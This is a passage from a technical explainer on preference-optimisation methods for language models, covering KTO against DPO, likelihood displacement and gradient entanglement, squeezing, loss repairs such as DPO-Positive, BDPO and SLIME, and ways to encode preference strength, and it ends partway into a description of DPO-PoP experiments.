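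The same thing happens to a correct label on an unusual case, such as a blunt reply that was the best answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data. A desirable response whose log-ratio is 40 below the reference point has about 7% of the maximum weight at $\beta=0.1$ and 96% at $\beta=0.01$.

### When labels conflict

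Saturation slows KTO down but does not give it a finite target. If a share $p$ of labels marks a response as desirable and the rest mark it as undesirable, the average slope with equal weights is

$$-(2p-1)\,\beta\,\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)$$

For any $p$ above one half, this derivative is negative at every value of $s$, so the loss keeps falling as the response becomes more likely. With two responses, one preferred 60% of the time, the log-ratio gap that minimises the loss at $\beta=0.1$ is 4.1 for DPO and 1 for IPO, but infinite for KTO.

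KTO's optimal policy always gives the majority's choice, which Ethayarajh and colleagues present as an advantage over DPO. When the reference policy strongly favours the minority's choice, DPO's finite gap may be too small to make the majority's choice more likely. However, KTO's optimal policy never gives the minority's choice, even if 49% of people prefer it, and they describe this as a fairness problem in the paper's impact statement. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO's infinite optimum applies more strongly to KTO, whose optimum is infinite whenever a majority exists. In a real run, the push towards that optimum is weak. With a 60% majority, it is only a fifth as strong as with unanimous labels, and it fades as the gap grows.

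### The original comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first split preference pairs into single examples and trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the SFT target responses. After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well. Without SFT, KTO was significantly better on the 7B and 30B Llama models, where DPO's answers became very long. The two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia.

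The differences were largest for an SFT version of Zephyr 7B trained on UltraFeedback. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO with $z_0=0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with $-\log\sigma$ in place of $1-\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

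Keeping only one response from each pair halved the data and removed every direct comparison, but KTO stayed well ahead of DPO. In the last row, which uses $-\log\sigma$, the weight no longer shrinks on the wrong side, and KTO's lead over DPO nearly disappears. This suggests that saturation accounts for most of the lead, although switching to $-\log\sigma$ also doubles the initial size of each step. KTO did worse than DPO on TyDi QA, a test of question answering in several languages, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

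Another experiment used as little as 10% of the desirable responses, with $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate. The Llama 7B model still matched or beat DPO trained on the full data. With that weight, KTO raises the probability of any response that more than 7% of labels mark as desirable. This makes sense if labels are missing at random, as they were here, but it could reward bad answers if most of the responses really are bad.

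Only one test used human judges, and it compared versions of Mistral 7B trained on OpenAssistant conversations. The judges preferred KTO's answer to the one in the data set in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, compared with 62.1% for DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, too close to show which method was better. In the same year, however, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved the win rate on HH-RLHF by only about half as much as DPO did.

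### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons are hard to make fair because researchers disagree about KTO's learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend two to ten times DPO's rate, starting at $5\times10^{-6}$, though they used DPO's default in their main comparisons. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses $1\times10^{-6}$ for KTO, half the rate it uses for DPO, because higher values made training worse.

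In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, using the same learning rate, $1\times10^{-6}$, for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO scored 51.2 on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1, but at 7 billion, KTO scored 80.2 and DPO scored 83.9. In a separate set of five runs per method at the smaller size, KTO led by 0.7 points, well within chance ($p=0.62$). Both of KTO's leads were much smaller than the 13.5-point lead from 2024. However, the same learning rate may not suit every method equally well, and by the original advice this one may have been too low for KTO.

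Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) came closest to matched tuning in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They gave each algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values of each of three hyperparameters, on summarisation and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. KTO was not among the consistent top performers, which were IPO, DPO, best-of-N and two reinforcement-learning methods. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, which probably helped it. The model had only 2 billion parameters.

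KTO's results under a change of subject are mixed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained OLMo 3 7B on preferences about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence. Without an SFT stage, 76.5% of the KTO model's answers were safe, against 58.1% for DPO. In another run, SFT on a stronger model's answers to prompts about violence raised the share of safe answers to 95.6%. Further training with DPO then lowered it to 63.1%, while KTO kept it above 95%. KTO did less well in summarisation. When Llama 3.1 8B learned from Reddit posts and then summarised news articles, KTO's win rate fell by 38 points. DPO's fell by 32, but the DPO model had gone through SFT first.

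## Why can the margin grow while the chosen response becomes less likely?

Models A and B from the worked example have the same implicit margin, 1.7, and therefore the same DPO loss, about 0.17. Yet the chosen response became 148 times as likely in A and 1/148 as likely in B. Since the loss is the same in both cases, whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely depends on how an update to one response affects the other, and on which texts gain the probability that the pair loses.

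### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues call the first of these effects gradient entanglement. The earlier comparison with SFT gave the changes that a pairwise step makes to the two log-probabilities, in terms of their gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$. For DPO, with $C=\eta\beta\sigma(-m)$, they are

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

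The gap changes by $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows it. But the change in each response also depends on the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$, and there are three possible outcomes. The first row of this table is the earlier example, where both gradients have length 1. The other rows keep the same angle between the gradients (cosine 0.8) but lengthen one of them. Changes are in units of $C$.

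| Outcome | Length of $g_w$, $g_l$ | Inner product | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The responses separate | 1, 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 | -0.2 | +0.4 |
| Both fall | 1, 1.5 | 1.2 | -0.2 | -1.05 | +0.85 |
| Both rise | 1.5, 1 | 1.2 | +1.05 | +0.2 | +0.85 |

The chosen response's probability therefore falls only if the cosine similarity between the two gradients is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert/\lVert g_l\rVert$, which requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient. If the gradients have equal lengths, their inner product cannot exceed the square of that length, so the chosen response's probability never falls, however similar the gradients are. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often has the longer gradient, which would explain why both probabilities fall more often than both rise.

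The same condition holds for any loss that depends only on the log-probability gap, including IPO's while the gap is below its target. If a loss pushes the chosen response up with weight $d_w$ and the rejected one down with weight $d_l$, the chosen response rises as long as

$$g_w\cdot g_l<\frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$$

For SimPO, $d_w/d_l$ is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. A longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient, and dividing by length partly compensates for that.

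### Shared words after the difference

Much of the entanglement comes from words that appear in both responses. If the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is the same sentence with "negative", the tokens before the difference have identical contexts, so the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities cancel. Training then raises the probability of "positive" and lowers that of "negative", as intended.

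The chosen response can lose probability on the tokens after the one that differs. The step pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "positive" and down after "negative", but the two contexts are so similar that each push affects both. The pushes differ in size because a token's log-probability has a gradient of $1-p$ with respect to its own logit, the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability $p$. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. If both carry over fully, "sentiment" becomes less likely in the chosen response too. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs that differ in one token, assuming that the shared tokens are at least as likely in the chosen response as in the rejected one. The predicted drop in likelihood increases with the length of the shared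 ending.

They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets such as "1 week to my Birthday!" The correct label was always the chosen response, in one of four formats:

- A single token: "Positive."
- A short suffix: "Positive sentiment."
- A long suffix: "Positive sentiment based on my judgement."
- A prefix and a suffix: "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement."

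Among the first three formats, the chosen response's log-probability rose only in the single-token one. It fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one. The cosine between the two gradients was negative for most of the single-token run, positive with the short suffix, and higher with the long one. In the fourth format, the team compared gradients token by token and found a negative cosine between "positive" and "negative" but a cosine close to 1 for some of the shared words.

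In both suffix formats, the chosen response became less likely even though the measured inner products were too small for the formula to predict a fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose. The inner product therefore seems more useful for identifying which data carry more risk than for predicting when a fall will begin.

Larger models behaved similarly. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on TL;DR, a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities rose and fell together from step to step, and both fell overall. Under SimPO and IPO, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses. The chosen response became more likely under SLiC-HF and three other methods that explicitly support its probability, and under SPPO, which gives each response a separate target.

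### Which responses gain the lost probability?

Shared endings cannot be the whole explanation. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term "likelihood displacement" and produced the effect with one-token responses and a single training prompt. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After brief SFT on the preferred token, the team trained with DPO. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

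| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

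Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The drop from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama is benign, because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. The smaller drop for "Sure" is catastrophic, because "No" became more likely.

Yuan and colleagues proved that a one-token chosen response always becomes more likely in a model where only the last layer learns. These results don't contradict that theorem, because Razin and colleagues also let the hidden state change. The hidden state is the vector that the network computes from the text so far, and the logit of a token $z$ is the inner product of the hidden state with the token's own vector, $W_z$. A DPO step moves the hidden state along $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, so the tokens whose vectors point in that direction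 gain the most.

For example, suppose that each token's vector is a single number that measures negativity, with "Yes" at -1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state by $1-1.5=-0.5$. This changes the logit of "Never" by -0.75, that of "No" by -0.5 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, but only because the model has become less negative in general. Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the same happens when the chosen and rejected tokens are close in meaning.

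For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states at every position of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

This score resembles the entanglement condition but uses hidden states in place of gradients, and a high score predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. Computing it for a data set takes one pass through the model and no training. The team ranked UltraFeedback pairs by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states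 predicted the falls. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses, so the team filtered data using a version of the score that corrects for length.

### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from an attempt to make two chat models safer. They sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A judge model then marked which responses were refusals. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and when both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. The training aimed only to make the models refuse and included no data that rewarded helpfulness.

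DPO instead made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, Gemma 2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on test prompts. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals. Preferring one refusal to another is much like preferring "No" to "Never", and as the probability of the chosen refusals fell, the models complied more often.

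Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the fall in the chosen response's likelihood and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response also prevented the fall in likelihood, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both tended to score high, and training on either type alone lowered refusal rates. DPO worked as intended on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models.

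The experiment used narrow data and two models from 2024, so these rates may differ under a full training recipe, which would mix in other data. It does show that a safety data set with correct labels can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO usually improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there.

### Squeezing towards the likeliest output

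Training against rejected responses that the model would almost never produce can also cause displacement. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) ran DPO on responses that came from sources other than the model. The chosen response, the rejected response and all the variants of them that they tracked became less likely. They say the lost probability moved to the output that was already the most likely, and call this the squeezing effect.

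This can happen because the model computes token probabilities with a softmax. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of token $y_l$ changes its logit by $-\eta(1-\pi(y_l))$ and the logit of every other token $i$ by $+\eta\,\pi(i)$. The logit of the most likely alternative therefore increases the most. The table shows the effect of one step with $\eta=1$ on four invented tokens.

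| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing D down lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but B and C lose almost ten points between them, and A gains all the probability that the other three lose. If the chosen response has B at this position, it becomes much less likely, although B was not the target. Pushing down A, the most likely token, raises the probability of all the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland prove that the target's probability always falls and that the most likely other token always gains. The remaining tokens only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is peaked and the rejected token is unlikely.

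In DPO, the chosen response also contributes to the gradient on the logits. Where both responses have the same context, the softmax terms in their contributions cancel, so the update raises only the chosen token's logit and lowers only the rejected token's. Squeezing requires different contexts, so it occurs mainly after the two responses diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated with both contributions and whole sequences. They suggest it might explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training, and why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model itself, which rarely have such low probability.

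Sampling from the model does not fully prevent displacement, however, because a rejected response can cause it by being too similar to the chosen one as well as by being too unlikely. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models themselves, and the danger there was that the two responses were too similar. Cai and colleagues found that a student's own failed programs make poor rejected responses, which also suggests that sampling from the model is not enough.

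Later papers extend the explanation based on unlikely rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives". These are rejected responses that still produce a disproportionately large gradient when the loss is already small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the downward push is amplified fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Its remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing optimisation method that favours flatter regions of the loss.

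### Repairs that support the chosen response

Most fixes change the loss so that it is no longer the same for models A and B. The table shows the loss on the worked example under DPO and four alternatives, with $\beta=0.1$ and illustrative values for the other settings.

| Loss | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| DPO plus likelihood term, $\alpha=1$ | 50.69 | 45.17 | 55.17 |
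| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=2$ | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Balanced preference optimisation, $\alpha=1$ | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The simplest fix adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1 and Nvidia for Nemotron-4. It raises the weight on the chosen response's gradient from $\beta\sigma(-m)$ to $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$, while the weight on the rejected response's gradient stays at $\beta\sigma(-m)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the chosen response's weight is 21 times the rejected one's before training and 66 times in model A. Displacement on that pair is then unlikely, but the training is mostly SFT. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) criticise the method for this reason. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes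 over 1% of UltraFeedback, the added term pushed the chosen responses towards a probability of 100%, far from the reference policy. Repeating each pair 100 times is unusual, though, and probably exaggerates the problem.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds support only when it is needed. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two implicit rewards, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big)$$

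The penalty is zero in model A because the chosen response is more likely than under the reference policy. In model B, $r_w$ is -0.5, so with $\lambda=2$ the penalty reduces the margin from 1.7 to 0.7. Cho and colleagues object that a low enough probability for the rejected response can still outweigh the penalty. This happens in the table, where model B's loss of 0.40 is higher than model A's but still below 0.69.

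Their own method, bounded DPO (BDPO), limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ in the DPO loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture probability cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability adds at most $\log 2\approx 0.69$ to the log-ratio gap. This gain cannot offset the chosen response's log-ratio of -5 in model B, so the loss ends up higher than before training. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. The guarantee is weaker with many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

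The bound also weakens the downward push on the rejected response as that response becomes less likely. The weight on the rejected response's gradient, relative to the chosen one's, is $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)$. For $\lambda=0.5$, this weight starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.05 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3. A long response's log-probability can fall that far early in training, after which BDPO mostly raises the chosen response's probability.

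Cho and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5 models, with a single run for each result:

| | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scores highest in each column, 0.7 to 0.9 points above the runner-up. Differences that small could be due to chance, and the order of the other three methods changes from column to column.

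*BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces balanced preference optimisation, which replaces the margin with the smaller of $r_w$ and $-\alpha r_l$. Each step then updates only the response that is further behind. In model B that is the chosen response, so the next step raises its likelihood and does not update the rejected one. On five sets of competition mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B averaged 41.0% with DPO, 44.9% with DPO-Positive and 46.7% with BPO. The size of the improvement is less clear because the 46.7% matches BPO's score with SLiC's hinge curve, whereas BPO scored 44.5% with DPO's logistic curve. An SFT version of the same base model scored 44.4%. One of the five sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, of which DPO solved 2 and BPO solved 9.

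Yuan and colleagues outline two fixes that keep the margin. The first divides the chosen and rejected gradients, $g_w$ and $g_l$, by their lengths before subtracting the second from the first. To first order, the chosen response's log-probability then changes by $\lVert g_w\rVert(1-\cos)$ and the rejected one's by $-\lVert g_l\rVert(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the gradients, so the chosen response can't become less likely and the rejected one can't become more likely. The second fix learns which tokens matter to the comparison and leaves the rest out of the loss, which would remove the gradient from endings that both responses share.

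### SLIME and penalised DPO

SLIME, which Afanasyev and Iov published in February 2026, supports both responses and stops widening the gap at a fixed point. It needs no reference policy. With $d$ for the gap in average log-probability per token, the loss on a pair is

$$-\lambda_w\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\big[\text{softplus}(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta)^{p}\big]+\lambda_d\max(0,\,m_h-d)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(d-m_s)\big)$$

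The first term is SFT on the chosen response. The second uses $\text{softplus}(u)=\log(1+e^u)$ to penalise low probabilities on individual tokens $t$ of the rejected response. With the paper's $\delta$ of 1.25, the penalty grows quickly once a token's probability drops below about 29%. Rejected responses contain plenty of correct grammar and sound reasoning, and this term is meant to stop the model from unlearning them. The last term widens the gap, but it pushes less beyond the soft margin $m_s=1$ and stops pushing beyond the hard margin $m_h=1.5$.

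Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback after SFT. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score, for which a judge marks a set of conversations out of ten, followed by the Arena-Hard score.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.56 / 7.5 | 5.40 / 32.1 | 4.71 / 7.6 |
| DPO | 4.92 / 11.1 | 5.30 / 39.0 | 5.15 / 11.8 |
| SimPO | 4.22 / 7.6 | 5.72 / 25.8 | 5.03 / 0.7 |
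| SLIME | 5.49 / 9.7 | 5.93 / 39.8 | 6.15 / 13.1 |

SLIME scored highest on MT-Bench for all three models. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored higher than SLIME with Llama, and SLIME's leads with the other two models were within the margins of error. In tests on Gemma, removing the SFT term lowered the MT-Bench score most, to 5.21, compared with 5.74 without the protection for rejected tokens and 5.90 without the hard margin. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from the SFT term, which is the oldest and simplest repair.

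Afanasyev and Iov take the collapse of SimPO's benchmark score to 0.7 as a sign that the model had unlearned its chosen responses. But the score doesn't measure the probabilities of those responses. Poor tuning could also have caused the collapse, since their $\gamma$ of 0.2 was below the range that SimPO's developers recommend.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) proposes penalised DPO, which adds a third response to each pair. This is the greedy response, which the reference policy produces by always picking the most likely next token. The loss lowers this response's probability, but only while the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. (Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, which usually stands for DPO-Positive.) The greedy response is close to the output that should gain most from squeezing, so the penalty might counter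 that effect, although Sun's stated aim is to correct the reference policy's tendencies.

On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, penalised DPO scored 46.4 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 41.8 for DPO and 44.0 for SimPO. With Gemma 2 9B, it scored 78.2, compared with 66.9 for DPO and 73.1 for SimPO. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Sun searched over settings and chose those with the best AlpacaEval 2 scores. Sun also does not report how the probabilities of the chosen responses changed. The penalty does not directly raise them, and the greedy response is sometimes a good answer, a problem that Sun leaves to future work.

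### When a fall is harmless or useful

A fall in the chosen response's probability can sound worse than it is. In model B, the 148-fold fall is spread over 40 tokens, each of which became about 12% less likely on average. A prompt also has many good answers, and the data set contains only one of them. If the model gives that answer a probability of 60% and training moves half of this to an equally good wording, the recorded answer falls to 30% but users get equally good answers.

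Some fall is even unavoidable if the chosen responses are typical of what the reference policy already writes. Suppose that they are samples from it. The average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

Any change to the policy's distribution lowers this average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a similar argument that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the argument depends on where the responses come from. Tajwar and colleagues saw chosen responses become more likely when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on other models' responses. But developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which brings the reference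 policy closer to the case where the argument holds. Ren and Sutherland found that the likelihood of chosen responses falls more after longer SFT.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that a fall in the chosen response's likelihood can help. Shi and colleagues trained Cohere's 7B and 35B Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, using six settings for each loss. A reward model compared the models' answers to 433 new prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other chat models. The best results usually came with a moderate log-probability for the chosen responses, not the highest. Models with lower log-probabilities for these responses also used more varied wording across prompts, which Shi and colleagues believe helped them on unfamiliar prompts.

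The opposite held for factual recall. On two sets of trivia questions, models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability answered more accurately. This makes sense if a factual question has one right answer and an open-ended request has many. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a different analysis in *Differential Information*. They use the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, scaled to sum to one over all responses, to describe what training has taught the model. If the ratio is concentrated on a few responses, training reinforces them, but if it is spread over many, training flattens the policy and lowers the probability of responses that were likely before, including the chosen ones. In their experiments, a spread-out ratio was associated with better instruction following and a concentrated one with better answers to knowledge questions.

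Both sets of results are correlations across training runs. The settings that lowered the chosen response's probability also changed much else, so the results do not prove that the fall caused the improvement. Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of this probability by testing an added likelihood term. The term made little difference to performance when it barely changed the chosen responses' probability, and sometimes reduced performance when it raised that probability.

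Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the chosen response's likelihood has fallen too far. One is a fall in the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Under DPO and IPO, this entropy rose at first, as alternatives to the chosen wording caught up, then fell as other tokens overtook it. Answers often began to get worse when entropy started to fall. Another sign is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability. This happened under the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising but probability moved to the thousands of other tokens, which makes outputs more random and can cause a model to switch languages mid-answer. Neither sign would necessarily reveal a failure like the one in the refusal experiment, because a model may be just as fluent and confident when it complies with a harmful request. Detecting that failure requires sampling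 answers and reading them.

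## Can a model be taught how large each margin should be?

A preference label shows which of two responses is better, but not by how much. DPO therefore treats a choice between two good explanations the same way as a choice between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Some methods add information about preference strength, usually from annotators' ratings or another model's scores, so the loss can treat pairs differently.

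### Four ways to use preference strength

Let $m$ be the implicit margin on a pair and $s$ the preference strength as a number, for example 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one. One option is to subtract the strength inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtract}}=-\log\sigma(m-s)$$

Meta trained Llama 2's reward model this way, with the difference between two explicit rewards in place of $m$. In 2024, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset (ODPO), which applies the same idea to the implicit margin, using an offset that depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. If each judgement is the reward difference plus the random noise that the Bradley-Terry model implies, $\sigma(m-s)$ is the probability that a person prefers the chosen response by more than $s$.

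Another option is to multiply the loss by the strength:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}}=-s\log\sigma(m)$$

A pair with a strength of 3 then counts as much as three copies of a pair with a strength of 1. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025) compared the two losses for training reward models and found that weighting worked better than subtracting.

A regression loss instead treats the strength as the correct value of the margin:

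$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regress}}=(m-s)^2$$

Here $s$ is usually the difference between two scores from a reward model. Fisch and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as reward-model distillation. Dividing the loss by $\beta^2$ gives IPO's loss with a separate target, $s/\beta$, for each pair. REBEL, published by Gao and colleagues the same year, repeats a similar regression in rounds. In each round, the current model generates pairs of responses, and the loss uses log-ratios against that model instead of a fixed reference policy.

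The remaining option is to infer a target margin during training from the model's own margins, with or without information about which preferences are stronger.

The table shows how strongly each of the first three losses pushes on the implicit margin of a single pair. Negative numbers mean the next step narrows the margin. The margin of 1.7 comes from models A and B in the worked example.

| Implicit margin | Subtract, $s=1$ | Subtract, $s=3$ | Weight, $s=1$ | Weight, $s=3$ | Regress, $s=1$ | Regress, $s=3$ |
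|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 10 | 14 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.7 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.46 | -1.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 | -8 | -4 |

Weighting always gives the strong preference three times the push of the slight one. Subtraction gives the two almost the same push while the model ranks the pair badly wrong, and the ratio grows towards $e^2\approx 7.4$ as the model's margin widens. Subtraction therefore mainly keeps strong preferences affecting training for longer, while weighting makes them count for more from the start.

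But neither loss sets a final size for the margin, because with one label per pair, both keep falling as the margin grows, however strong the preference is. Regression does set a size, and so does margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO), which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024. MMPO replaces the label "chosen" with a probability of $\sigma(s)$, so its loss is lowest when the implicit margin is exactly $s$.

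The losses also differ when annotators disagree. Suppose that 60% of people slightly prefer $y_1$ ($s=1$) and 40% strongly prefer $y_2$ ($s=3$). The best implicit margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$ is 0.41 for DPO and 0.40 with subtraction, so both favour the majority's choice. The margin is -0.69 with weighting and -0.6 with regression, because the minority's stronger preference outweighs the majority's. That may be the better outcome, but only if annotators mean the same thing by "strongly".

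### Asking which preference is stronger

Annotators who agree on which response is better may still rate it differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose avoiding ratings altogether. An annotator sees two preferences, such as A over B for one prompt and C over D for another, and says which is stronger. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the weaker preference's margin as the target for the stronger one:

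$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}}=-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}}-\text{clip}(\hat m_{\text{weak}},\,0,\,10)\big)$$

Here $\hat m_{\text{weak}}$ is the weaker pair's implicit margin under a slowly updated copy of the model, clipped to between 0 and 10. No gradient flows through this term, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Each comparison therefore trains the model only on the stronger pair. All margins start at zero, so the first step is an ordinary DPO step, and the targets grow as the model learns. The annotator only has to rank the pairs by strength of preference.

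In the main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, where each response has a score from language models acting as judges. They used the score differences to generate 120,000 comparisons, two for each preference pair, and selected the comparisons in two ways:

- The iterative variant compares every pair with two weaker ones, so each pair serves as the stronger one equally often.
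- The random variant compares pairs at random. A pair at the 90th percentile of strength is then the stronger one 90% of the time, and a pair at the 10th percentile only 10% of the time. The model trains on the first pair nine times as often, which makes this variant a mixture of subtracting and weighting.

These are averages over six training runs. The win rates are against DPO, with the reward model UltraRM as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length. The last column is the rank correlation between implicit margins and score differences on test pairs.

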